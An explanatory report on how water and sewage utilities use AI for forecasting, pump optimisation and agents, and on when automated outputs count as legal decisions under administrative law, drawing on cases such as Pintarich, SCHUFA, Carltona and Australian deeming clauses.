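# AI in water and sewage services and the legal limits on automated decisions

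## Water utilities, the decisions they take and the AI they use

A water utility draws water from rivers, reservoirs or the ground, makes it safe to drink, and pumps it through pipes to homes and businesses. A sewage utility collects the used water, often mixed with rain from roofs and streets, cleans it and returns it to a river or the sea. Many organisations do both. *Europe's Water in Figures* (2026), the statistical report of EurEau, the European federation of water services, reports that 97% of people are connected to a public water supply and 90% to a sewer. Almost none of them can switch to another network, because nobody lays a second set of pipes down the same street. This is one reason regulators and courts supervise utilities more closely than ordinary businesses.

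Water utilities have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. Much of this work is engineering, such as setting pump speeds, where nobody is legally entitled to a particular decision. But a utility, or the public authority responsible for it, also decides what a household owes, whether a factory may discharge into a river and who must stop watering the garden in a drought. These decisions carry legal duties, and it is far from clear that software can meet them.

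### Four kinds of decision

Operators decide every few minutes which pumps to run, how far to open valves and how much of each chemical to add to the water. In a sewer network, they choose which tanks to fill first when it rains. Where rain and wastewater share a pipe, a storm can bring more than the pipe and the treatment works can hold. The surplus then spills through an overflow into a river or the sea, so even a valve setting can affect people downstream.

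Planning investment means deciding which pipes to replace and which treatment works to extend, and in what order. Streets low on the list keep their old pipes, and keep having bursts, for years longer. Water companies in England and Wales plan to spend £290 billion on infrastructure over 25 years, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025). Across Europe, EurEau's members name infrastructure renewal as their biggest challenge, and EurEau considers the current pace of pipe replacement far too slow to prevent decay.

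Utilities also make decisions about individual customers, including whether to connect a property, what to bill, whether someone qualifies for a discount, and whether to cut off the supply. A common discount in England and Wales is the social tariff, which Ofwat, the economic regulator for water there, describes as a reduced tariff for eligible customers. A decision like this matters little to the utility but can matter a great deal to the household. Since 1999 the law in England and Wales has forbidden companies to disconnect a home over unpaid bills.

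Finally, there are decisions about tariffs, permits to take water from a river or put treated sewage into it, and restrictions on water use when supplies run short. The average household bill in England and Wales rose by 27% in 2025-26 and by a further 5.4%, or £33, in 2026-27, increases that Ofwat (2026) links to £104 billion of investment by 2030. Restrictions are also becoming more routine. In *Hitzesommer 2025* (2025), a survey by VKU, the German association of municipal utilities, three quarters of water suppliers expected bottlenecks to become more frequent. Some had already restricted water use, or their municipality had asked them to.

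### Who takes them

Water utilities differ in who owns the pipes and who runs them. In the simplest arrangement, a municipal department does both, sometimes for several municipalities together. Elsewhere, the municipality owns the pipes and a publicly owned company provides the service. Under full privatisation, a private company owns and runs everything, generally under a public regulator. Some places mix these arrangements, for example by having a private operator run pipes that the municipality still owns.

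The table shows who typically decides, with Germany as the model for the two public arrangements and England and Wales for the private one.

| Decision | Municipal department | Publicly owned company | Private company under a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps, valves, treatment | The department's operators | The company's operators | The company's operators |
| Investment | The council, on the department's proposal | Management and supervisory board | The company proposes; the regulator decides how much customers' bills may fund |
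| Single customers | Municipal officials, under public law | Company staff, usually under a contract | Company staff, under statute and the regulator's rules |
| Tariffs | Elected councillors, by by-law | Usually the supervisory board | The company, within limits from the regulator |
| Permits | Water authority | Water authority | Environmental regulator |
| Water-use restrictions | Municipality or supplier | Municipality or supplier | The company, under a statutory power |

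In Germany a customer's legal position also depends on whether the utility operates under public or private law. The *Branchenbild der deutschen Wasserwirtschaft 2025* (ATT, BDEW, DBVW, DVGW, DWA and VKU, 2026), an account by six industry associations, counts about 5,600 water suppliers, most of them small and municipal. A supplier under public law can charge fees only if elected councillors have passed a by-law allowing it. A supplier under private law charges prices, which its supervisory board usually sets, and elected councillors have a say on that board. Households can challenge a fee in the administrative court or a price in the civil court, and the competition authorities can step in on prices if they suspect abuse. Sewage disposal is a public duty of the municipality, which usually obliges properties to connect.

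Water regulation in England and Wales is being reformed. The government plans to abolish Ofwat and transfer its work to a single new regulator, along with the water functions of the Drinking Water Inspectorate, the Environment Agency and Natural England. Abolition was the main recommendation of a commission on the water sector. The law firm Slaughter and May attributes the government's quick agreement to a consensus among those involved that Ofwat had failed to deal with the sector's problems. Clifford Chance's *Reforming the UK water industry* (2026) adds that licences to take water will move into the general system of environmental permits, and that a new ombudsman will be able to make binding decisions on customers' complaints. For now, Ofwat still determines what companies may charge through its price reviews.

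Under all three arrangements, environmental regulators outside the utility issue permits. They also choose which sites to inspect and when to enforce. *Diving into AI?* (Borgomeo, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) discusses how AI could help with each of these tasks. The AI system used may therefore belong to the regulator rather than the utility.

### What the AI does

Forecasting models learn from past records to estimate things such as tomorrow's demand, the chance that a pipe will burst or the hour at which a sewer will overflow. Ramachandran (2025), in *Water Demand Forecasting of District Metered Areas through Learned Consumer Representations*, forecasts demand for separately metered sections of a supply network. The method groups customers by the shape of their hourly consumption, then feeds these groups and past demand into a neural network. In a six-month test on real districts, it reduced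 the average percentage gap between forecast and actual demand by 4.9% in the best case. The gain is modest, but utilities make such forecasts every day.

A forecast has an effect only when an operator or an optimiser acts on it. An optimiser is software that searches for the option with the best score on a stated objective. For pumps, it can vary which ones run in each hour and how far the valves open, but it must keep enough pressure at every tap and enough water in every tank. Its objective is the lowest electricity bill for the day, calculated by multiplying the energy used in each hour by that hour's price and adding up the results. The resulting schedule typically fills the tanks while power is cheap.

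Demand and prices never exactly match their forecasts, so *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) uses probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of values with a likelihood for each. Someone then has to decide how much risk of low pressure a given saving is worth, because that cannot be calculated from hydraulics.

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular network or plant, updated with live sensor readings. Staff can close a valve in the model and see whose pressure drops before they close it in the street. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) applies the idea to Jordan, where about half of the water utilities produce earns no revenue because of leaks, theft and metering errors. The design connects EPANET, a standard program for simulating flow and pressure in pipes, to live sensor data and to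 language-model agents that monitor the network and advise its operators. It is a proof of concept, and many utilities would have to build a hydraulic model first. EurEau could confirm that such models exist only for sewers serving 26% of Europeans, although it believes the true share is much higher.

Language-model agents are the newest of these tools. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code on request. An agent is such a model with a goal, access to other software and permission to work through several steps on its own. Chandrasekeran (2025), in *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities*, a white paper for the International Water Association, illustrates the progression from older AI, which predicts that a pipe will fail, to a language model, which drafts the incident report, to an agent, which adjusts the pump schedule. Researchers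 are already working on such agents. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) uses them for real-time control of urban drainage, to reduce flooding and sewer overflows, and *WaterAdmin* (2026) uses them to coordinate the optimisation of a community's water distribution.

*AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* (Mounce, Mounce and Boxall, 2025) describes a test in which several language-model agents calibrated a network model and planned pump operation on two benchmark networks. The agent that worked by writing code was the most accurate. Reasoning in ordinary language lacked numerical precision, and connecting the models to calculation tools made them more reliable. A language model should probably call an optimiser rather than do the optimisation itself.

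Results from working utilities are harder to find. Chandrasekeran gives a 15–20% cut in manual workload as an example of what AI can bring, but cites no source for the figure. In water quality, Borgomeo and colleagues found few AI tools that managers and regulators had adopted. They also found that researchers had focused far more on prediction and efficiency than on what users need, including explanations they can trust.

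### How much utilities use it

Surveys of AI uptake give very different results, mostly because they measure different things. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) found that 12 (24%) of 49 randomly sampled large American utilities had used AI in some form, always as an experiment or as part of a process that people still ran. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, reports that 2% of utilities use AI at scale. Use at scale is a much stricter test than use in some form, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline.

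Water utilities are trying out AI in many projects, but limited expertise and difficulty using their data are slowing them down. Xylem's *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* (2026), a vendor's page, cites a count by the firm Bluefield Research of 107 AI projects that utilities led in 2025. The American Water Works Association's *State of the Water Industry Report* (2026) says utilities are exploring AI cautiously. When the engineering firm Black & Veatch (2026) asked more than 600 people in the American water industry to rate their expertise from 0 to 5, the average was 1.78 for data science and AI and 1.69 for digital twins. In the same survey, 70% said they collected enough data, but only 19% said they used it effectively.

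In Germany, half of the respondents to VKU's *Moderne Daseinsvorsorge ist digitale Daseinsvorsorge* (2025) used AI in their daily work, mainly for internal processes and customer service. VKU's members also supply energy and broadband and collect waste, so the figure for water alone could be quite different. English and Welsh water companies report that they already use AI in network management, maintenance, customer service and reports to the regulator, according to the summary of Ofwat's first AI plan in Whittaker's *AI in the water sector* (2026). Ofwat published the plan on 12 June 2026 and encourages wider use, including in leak detection and billing, according to Kurrant's *Ofwat Backs AI For The Water Sector* (2026). The plan leaves companies responsible for whatever their AI produces.

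### The duties that come with public power

Administrative law in most democracies imposes similar duties on bodies with public power when they make decisions that affect a person's rights, though the details differ. The body must stay within its legal powers. An authority that may restrict garden watering in a drought, for example, cannot use that power to punish late payers. The body must also consider relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones, so an official deciding on a social tariff considers the household's income but not how often the customer has complained.

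The body must also give the people affected a fair chance to put their side before the decision is final. It must give reasons. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) ties this duty to the ability to contest a decision, since a person who cannot learn why the authority refused can hardly challenge the refusal. The body's decisions must be open to review by a court or another independent body that can set them aside.

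Whether software can help to meet these duties depends a good deal on its type. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. A person writes a hand-coded rule, such as one that starts a pump when a tank falls below two metres, and an engineer can check it line by line. A black-box model learns its rule from data in a form that people cannot read, and an explanation after the fact may only approximate what the model did. Hand-coded systems are easier to check, but they move discretion, the legal power to choose between several lawful outcomes, from the official handling a case to whoever wrote the program.

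Among the four kinds of decision, a pump schedule seems to require none of these duties and a disconnection all of them, but in other cases it is harder to tell what a machine may decide. A bill that multiplies a meter reading by a fixed rate is a decision about a single customer, yet it requires almost no judgment. A valve setting is an engineering decision, but when water runs short it can also determine which district goes without. The German project aKtIv has developed an AI-based network control system for such shortages, and *Einsatz einer auf künstlicher Intelligenz basierenden Netzsteuerung in der öffentlichen Wasserversorgung* (Beh, 2026) examines the legal issues it raises.

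## When a machine's output counts as a legal decision

To challenge something a utility's software has done, a person usually has to show first that there was a decision. An administrative decision, such as a permit, a charge or a ban, is an act by which a body with public power settles someone's legal position. A discharge permit allows a factory to do something that was unlawful the day before, and a bill obliges a household to pay. In 1895 the German jurist Otto Mayer described the administrative act as an official pronouncement of what is lawful for a particular person in a particular case. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023), an account of fully automated decisions in German law, notes that many lawyers still see Mayer's idea in today's statute.

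Much of what a utility does falls outside this definition. A physical operation, such as starting a pump, changes the state of the network but not anyone's rights. A preparatory step is a conclusion that contributes to a later decision, such as an engineer's recommendation to refuse a permit. Information tells people something without binding them. In *Germany*, a chapter on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) classify official warnings, especially environmental ones, as information. On that view, a text message asking customers to save water is information, while a ban on watering gardens is a decision even if it is also sent by text.

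Preparatory steps are the hardest to classify, because the same output can be a step in one procedure and the decision in another. For example, machines have marked multiple-choice exams for decades. Ludwigs and Velling report that some scholars want each exam checked carefully to establish whether the machine's mark is already the final result or only prepares it.

### What follows from the label

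The duties to hear people, give reasons, notify them of the outcome and accept review apply to decisions. They usually don't apply to operations, such as opening a sewer gate. Someone whose cellar floods because a sewer was badly run may be able to claim damages, but the operator did not have to consult her before opening the gate.

In Germany, the general rules on administrative acts cover fully automated decisions, so these duties apply to them too. But since 1976, German authorities that use automatic equipment to issue decisions have been able to do so without a hearing or a signature and, in some circumstances, without giving reasons. Ludwigs and Velling attribute these exceptions mainly to the small storage capacity of early computers, a justification they think no longer holds.

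They don't conclude that every use of the exceptions is now unlawful. A signature adds little to a machine-produced document that makes its origin clear. In discussing hearings, they point to a 2017 rule that requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and that the automated procedure would miss.

### A letter with no conclusion behind it

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether a letter from the tax office was a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of" estimated interest.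 Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and it eventually waived only a very small part of the interest. He argued that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again.

Two of the judges rejected the argument, although they read the letter much as he did. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their test as having two parts: someone must actually have reached a conclusion in their mind, and there must be some outward sign of it. Pintarich's letter met the second requirement, but the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive such a large sum. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and that people might feel less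 able to rely on official letters, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that a decision usually involves human thought, but thought this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Several Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and the statute on registering business names expressly allowed a computer program to make decisions that count as the agency's own. Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. An official with no conceivable authority would still bind nobody, so people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher.

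The ruling is narrower than the two-part test suggests. A human officer was in charge of the request and the software only assembled text, so the court did not have to decide what happens when an agency intends a program to decide by itself. The majority also accepted that their description of a decision might not fit every issue. They distinguished an earlier case in which two organisations wanted to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council in that case had implicitly refused one permit by granting the other, whether or not it had thought about the refusal. A water authority could likewise implicitly refuse one applicant by approving another, if the river can supply only one of them.

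Kerr's approach seems better for automated systems, because the person affected can read the letter but cannot know what the official was thinking. It could, however, let a software fault bind an authority to thousands of waivers that nobody intended. Kerr answered that Australian law sometimes lets an authority treat a seriously flawed decision as having no effect and make it again. The tax office had chosen not to argue this.

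### A score that settles the outcome

Five years later, the EU's highest court had to decide whether a credit score counted as a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, uses data about people to estimate things such as how likely they are to repay a loan, and passes the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

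The CJEU (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which in principle forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

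Much of the reasoning concerned what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. OQ would then have had no right to have SCHUFA explain the calculation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might have had to explain it to her, but could not have done so, since banks generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

The test is hard to apply because it depends on what somebody else does with the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact about lenders. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank relies on it and a preparatory step when another bank reads the whole file. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a commentator's objection that the court has replaced an objective criterion, whether a person intervened, with a vaguer one, how far the score influenced that person.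 Influence may be hard to prove, and the commentator believes this weakens legal protection.

This criticism is fair, since an applicant cannot see how often staff depart from the scores they receive. But the older criterion is also weak, because a company can meet it by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advises businesses to distinguish a score that automatically rules people out from one that plays a supporting role in an overall assessment, and to document how much weight the score carries. A record of how often staff went against the score would probably be the most useful evidence for either side.

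Some cases are still easy to decide. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that no human had taken part in the rejection and that a credit agency's score had been decisive. The authority applied Article 22 to the credit agency.

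*Pintarich* and *SCHUFA* do not strictly contradict each other, because the Australian judges had to decide whether an official had used a statutory power, while the CJEU had to decide whether a data protection rule covered a private company. Their approaches still differ greatly, since the Australian majority focused on an official's state of mind and the CJEU on the effect on the person.

### Why a traffic light is an administrative act

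German courts have long accepted decisions that no official considers individually, such as a red light that obliges whoever is in front of it to stop. In *Kein Anordnungsanspruch auf Abänderung einer bestehenden Ampelschaltung* (2023), VG Bayreuth, a Bavarian administrative court, restated the settled view that each light signal is an administrative act, specifically a general order, which binds everyone in a given situation instead of one named person. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer classify motorway speed limits the same way when algorithms set them in real time.

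Scholars have argued since the 1950s about whether a machine can issue an administrative act. Critics held that an official measure requires an act of human will. Others replied that officials exercise their will when they decide to automate a procedure, which makes the results the authority's own, and Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer add that German law already recognises permits that arise from the authority's silence, without anyone declaring an intention to grant them. Since 2017, federal law has expressly recognised fully automated administrative acts, but only where a legal provision allows them and the authority has no discretion or margin of appreciation.

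Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1994), also treated traffic lights as an exercise of public power, but emphasized how the authority sets the signals and the length of their phases. This is close to the Austrian constitutional test of determining influence, which requires an automated decision to be traceable to the authority's will.

If a traffic light's signal can be an administrative act, so can a binding order from another machine. The authority could hardly disown such an order as the Australian tax office disowned its letter, by arguing that no official had thought about it. The order would also have to be clear, a requirement that the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages) applies to pedestrian lights.

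People could also challenge the order, though perhaps only for a short time. The man who went to court in Bayreuth wanted the city to run a set of traffic lights for fewer hours because he disliked waiting at them on his way home from work shortly after 5 a.m. The time limit for challenging a traffic sign starts when a driver first comes across it, and these lights had operated unchanged for about 15 years. The court considered any challenge to the programme itself too late, even though the man said a recent diversion had forced him to use that route. A customer could similarly lose the right to object to an automated water restriction well before it caused her any difficulty.

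Ludwigs and Velling support exempting traffic lights from the requirement of a specific legal basis because the lights pose none of the dangers it is meant to prevent. It is much less obvious that this is true of a system that imposes and lifts watering bans as forecasts change, since someone has to weigh competing needs for the water. Most water equipment, such as a valve, also differs from a traffic light because it physically controls the water without forbidding anything, whereas a red light forbids a driver to move but leaves her physically able to.

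### Five water cases

Neither *Pintarich* nor SCHUFA was about water, so the table applies their reasoning and the German categories by analogy.

| Output | Best classification | How clear it is | Duties that usually follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump setting | Operation | Clear | None towards individual customers |
| Sewer overflow release | Operation under a permit | Mostly clear; contested where software chooses who bears the spill | They attach to the permit, not to each release |
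| Planned supply interruption | Operation if it is for repairs; arguably a decision if it rations water | Contested | Often notice; a hearing, reasons and appeal only if it is a decision |
| Ranked list of pipes to replace | Preparatory step | Clear in form; contested where the council always follows the list | None for the list itself |
| Disconnection for non-payment | Decision | Clear, but the step that counts as the decision is contested | Notice, hearing, reasons and appeal under public law; contract rules under private law |

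A new pump setting does not change any customer's legal position. Even if an operator considers the setting far more carefully than the tax officer considered the interest on Pintarich's tax debt, it is still an engineering choice rather than a ruling on someone's rights. SCHUFA doesn't help a customer either, because it concerns scores that evaluate people from their personal data. A setting might count as a legal decision in a shortage, when it can amount to rationing.

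**Sewer overflow release.** The environmental regulator made the relevant decision when it issued the permit. A release within the permit's conditions carries out that decision, and one outside them breaches the permit, but neither is itself a decision.

The classification becomes doubtful when an optimiser can choose between outlets and sends the spill past a fishery to protect a beach. This is still an operation under the German definition, because no one's legal position changes. Yet the fishery suffers because of the objective weights, the numbers that set how much each aim counts in the optimiser's score. If there is a decision worth challenging, it is probably the choice of those weights. The Austrian court similarly emphasised the setting of the signal phases. An order closing the beach would resemble a red light, while a warning to swimmers about the spill would only be information.

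Suppose a water supplier shuts off the water to a street for a planned four-hour valve replacement. The supplier will say that the law or the contract already allows interruptions for repairs, so customers' rights have not changed. A customer may answer that she is entitled to water and that the supplier suspended this entitlement during the repair. The supplier probably has the better argument. It may still owe her advance notice, but that duty does not prove that there was a legal decision.

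A utility that rations water by cutting off districts in turn, however, is choosing who goes without, and a timetable that tells households when they may draw water looks much like a general order. Messages to customers could also raise the problem from *Pintarich*. For example, the scheduling software might wrongly tell a patient on home dialysis that her street is exempt. On the majority's approach, there is no exemption if no official reached that conclusion. Kerr would look at whether the utility normally grants exemptions in this way and how people would understand the message.

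A **ranked list of pipes** is formally a preparatory step, since the council or the company's board still has to adopt an investment programme. The trial judge in *Pintarich* cited the Australian rule that courts ordinarily review final or operative decisions, not conclusions reached along the way, but the Federal Court of Australia found this rule of little help in deciding whether the letter in that case was a decision. If councillors adopt the software's list unchanged every year, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the list is in effect the decision. However, Article 22 protects people from automated decisions about them, and this software scores pipes.

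Even the final programme may not settle any individual household's legal position, so residents at the bottom of the list could have nothing to appeal against. They might also have nobody to ask about the ranking if the councillors do not understand it and the software vendor owes residents no explanation. An owner ordered to replace her own lead pipe would be in a stronger position, because the order would be a decision about her even if the ranking that led to it was not.

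Disconnection for non-payment, where the law permits it, deprives a particular household of water because of a judgment about that household's debt. A German supplier operating under public law would probably have to treat the disconnection as an administrative decision, while one operating under private law would be enforcing a contract. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to both, because it covers private companies as well as authorities.

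The timing of the decision remains contested. The disconnection notice is the most obvious candidate, because closing the valve remotely only carries the decision out. But the decision could come earlier if an outside agency scores customers on how likely they are to pay and the utility sends a notice to nearly everyone with a low score. On the CJEU's reasoning, the score would itself be a decision, and the household could ask the agency to explain it. This is less certain if the utility calculates the score itself, because the judgment dealt with a score that one company passed to another.

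A customer in Australia might do better under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, though Pintarich himself lost because the test requires a mental process for a decision. If software issued the notice and no official had considered her case, she could argue that there was no decision to disconnect her, and so no legal basis for cutting off the water. This argument would fail if a statute treated the program's output as the utility's own decision.

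## Who holds the power to decide and whether a machine can exercise it

In an English drought, the water company can ban hosepipe use, the Environment Agency can permit the company to take more water from a river, and the Secretary of State, a government minister, can make a drought order that also restricts businesses. A drought order issued by the company would have no legal force.

The main legal objection to decisions by machine starts from this division of powers. A statute gives a power to a particular office or body, which may delegate it only as the law allows. A computer program is not an office-holder, so its output binds no one until an authorised person adopts it. The objection applies however good the software is, just as even an excellent consultant's advice has no legal force until someone with the power acts on it.

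In *AI and Public Law* (2025), the UK Supreme Court judge Philip Sales thinks officials considering automation should first ask whether they have the legal power to decide this way. He doubts that this requirement is a serious obstacle for decision support, where an official considers the software's output and then decides, but it becomes one when nobody judges the individual case.

### How strictly the law names the decision-maker

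Some powers can be exercised only by the person who holds them. In *Davis* (2023), discussed on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, people had asked Australia's immigration minister to replace a tribunal's ruling with a more favourable one. Junior officials applied the criteria in the minister's written instructions and never passed the requests on. The High Court of Australia held that they had exceeded their authority, even though the minister had approved the criteria, because Parliament had reserved this judgment about the public interest to the minister personally. Using a program to apply the same criteria would presumably have been unlawful too.

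Other powers belong to an organisation. The English power to ban hosepipe use belongs to the water company, which has no mind of its own and can act only through others. A rule must determine whose acts count as the company's, and it is less obvious that a machine's acts could never count. But the statute allows a ban only if the company "thinks" it has, or may soon have, a serious shortage of water. A court that read "thinks" as strictly as the majority in *Pintarich* read "decision" would want to know which person had thought so.

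### Officials who act for a minister

Ministers cannot personally make the thousands of decisions that statutes assign to them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company objected that an official, not the minister, had made the wartime decision to requisition its factory. The English Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was, constitutionally, the minister's own, and that the minister answered for it to Parliament. Illingworth's *Medieval institutions* quotes a modern judicial statement of this Carltona principle, which likewise refers to a member of the department for whom the minister "accepts responsibility".

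The Carltona principle covers only part of the water sector. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions* explains that a minister's officials need no formal delegation, whereas some other public bodies depend on a statutory power to delegate, which courts may have to infer. Carltona can therefore apply to a drought order, which the minister makes, but not to the Environment Agency's permit or the company's hosepipe ban.

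Parliament can also exclude the Carltona principle. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered a 1970s order, signed by a junior minister, to detain the Irish republican Gerry Adams. The legislation dealt separately with making such orders and signing them. Daly reports in *Escape from Carltona?* that the court thought this separation must have been deliberate and was enough to displace the principle. The Secretary of State therefore had to consider the case personally. According to Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*, courts should look at the legislation's framework and wording and the gravity of the consequences. On that last factor, an order cutting off a town's water supply for part of each day would need closer attention from the minister than a routine form.

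There is a reasonable argument for extending the Carltona principle to software. The principle treats the official as acting for the minister, who remains responsible, so it might not matter whether a person or a program makes the decision. It exists because there are too many decisions for one person to make, which is at least as good a reason to use a computer. But a minister can question an official, and an official can notice an unusual case and ask for instructions. If nobody in the department can explain why a program refused an application, the minister can tell Parliament very little about the decision.

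Sales says that nobody can assume Carltona extends to automated systems, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a machine. Legislators often did not have such systems in mind. In England and Wales, the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) lists the lawfulness of using an automated system for a particular statutory function among the unanswered questions. New Zealand is at a similar stage. Its government asked for a review in April 2026, and the New Zealand Law Commission (2026) notes that the country has no overarching law on the subject.

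### Statutes that treat a computer's decision as an official's

A parliament can remove the uncertainty with a deeming clause, which treats a computer's decision as the decision of a named official. Australia's best-known example is section 6A of its social security administration statute. HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) explains that the head of the department may arrange for computer programs under their control to make decisions, and that each decision counts as the department head's own. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* dates the clause to 2001 and says that similar clauses have since appeared in other Australian statutes.

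Britain did something similar in 1998, but its law treats the computer, rather than an official, as having made the decision. *Use of computers*, a section of the Social Security Act 1998, allows a computer to make a decision if an officer is responsible for its operation. Counsel's *Good decision making* points out that the section presumes human responsibility, and that Parliament passed the Act long before large language models existed.

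The Parliament of Australia added a much more detailed clause to the country's biosecurity law in the *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021*. The Director of Biosecurity may let programs make certain decisions about goods, ships and ballast water, and a decision is valid "without any state of mind being formed". For these decisions, Parliament removed the need for the mental process that *Pintarich* had required three years earlier. The Director must take reasonable steps to ensure that the program relies on grounds an officer could have used. An officer can substitute another decision if it would be more appropriate, and an earlier human decision about the same goods prevails over a conflicting electronic one. The Director must also specify which decisions a program may make, who may use it and on what conditions, according to the notes to the resulting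 instrument (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023).

OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, requires express statutory authority whenever a system itself makes an administrative decision. It also requires the statute to name a responsible person by position or title. That person can be a body with its own legal personality, so a water corporation could presumably be responsible for decisions made by its own software. A customer would then know which organisation was responsible, but not which individual to question.

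Under statutory deeming clauses, a machine's output can bind people without anyone adopting it. The rule that a machine lacks authority to decide is therefore a default that legislation can displace. These statutes still don't make the machine an office-holder, because the decision legally belongs to an official or remains an official's responsibility.

A clause of this kind settles who made a decision, but the decision can still be unlawful. In 2022 Australia changed its rules so that officials had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling benefits for breaking certain conditions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigated the cancellations that followed. According to Information Age's *Not lawful*, the computer system still cancelled payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, without any check by the system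 or the officers on whether cancellation was right. The cancellations affected 1,009 people. They were made under the same Act that contains section 6A, and Austaxpolicy's summary of the Ombudsman's report confirms that they were unlawful. A utility could make the same mistake if its council introduced a hardship exception and nobody updated the disconnection software.

Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*.

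### Algorithms as tools with human-set goals

A water meter's reading determines the amount of a bill, but nobody thinks the utility has delegated its power to the meter. If a decision-making program is a tool in the same sense, its output is already the act of whoever uses it, and no official needs to adopt it.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, concluded that machine learning in American agencies could satisfy the constitutional limits on delegation if people state the algorithm's goal mathematically. Congress may not hand its legislative power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide it, but courts have accepted very vague principles, such as acting in the public interest. A learning algorithm needs a much more precise goal, because it cannot run without a mathematical one. Courts also distrust delegation to private parties, who may use public power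 for their own benefit, but Coglianese and Lehr noted that an algorithm has no interests of its own.

The argument that a program is an official's instrument is strongest when the official who holds the power sets the program's goal. Suppose a statute allows restrictions on water use in a "serious" shortage, and a program imposes them whenever the forecast chance of empty reservoirs exceeds 5%. Most of the discretion lies in choosing the 5% threshold. The program resembles an instrument if the authorised official chose that threshold and can defend it. But if a data scientist chose it while tuning the model, an unauthorised person has made much of the decision, however precise the formula is.

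American delegation doctrine mainly limits what Congress may give to an agency, whereas the English *Carltona* doctrine concerns who may act for the office that the legislature has chosen. *Davis* shows that the two can lead to very different results, since the officials there lacked the power to apply the criteria even though the minister had set them.

Technology has also changed since 2017. An optimiser still needs a precise goal, which an agency can state when it trains a model to predict pipe bursts, for example. A large language model will act on written instructions as vague as a statute, but the agency then relies on goals that the developer set during training, which it may not know in detail.

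### The Austrian test of determining influence

Austria's Constitutional Court took a middle position in 1987, when it upheld rules allowing authorities to issue decisions by computer. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the official notes to a 2026 reform bill, the court did not require a decision to have a signature, an identifiable official who approved it, or a basis in any particular person's mental process. The majority in *Pintarich* held the opposite on the last point.

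The court set other conditions in place of an individual's act of will. The decision must clearly belong to a particular authority, and it must be clear from the text that a computer produced it. The authority must also have actually caused the decision to be issued, which means it must be able to exercise a determining influence ("bestimmender Einfluss") on the automated process.

An earlier ruling, from 1980, had described two ways to trace a computer's output to the authority's will. An official with the power to decide can approve the printout, or can approve the program in advance if it leaves the staff who operate it no choice. Staff may enter data during the process as long as the rules completely determine what they enter. For example, a clerk can type in a meter reading but cannot decide which customers should get a lower one.

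This is fairly easy to apply to fixed rules. For example, a program might multiply the volume of wastewater by the rate in a municipal by-law. The head of the authority can read the rule, test it and approve it. Every later bill follows from that approval, because the program fixes the result for each possible input in advance. According to the notes, even some discretionary decisions could work this way, if the authority can decide beforehand how it will use its discretion in typical cases.

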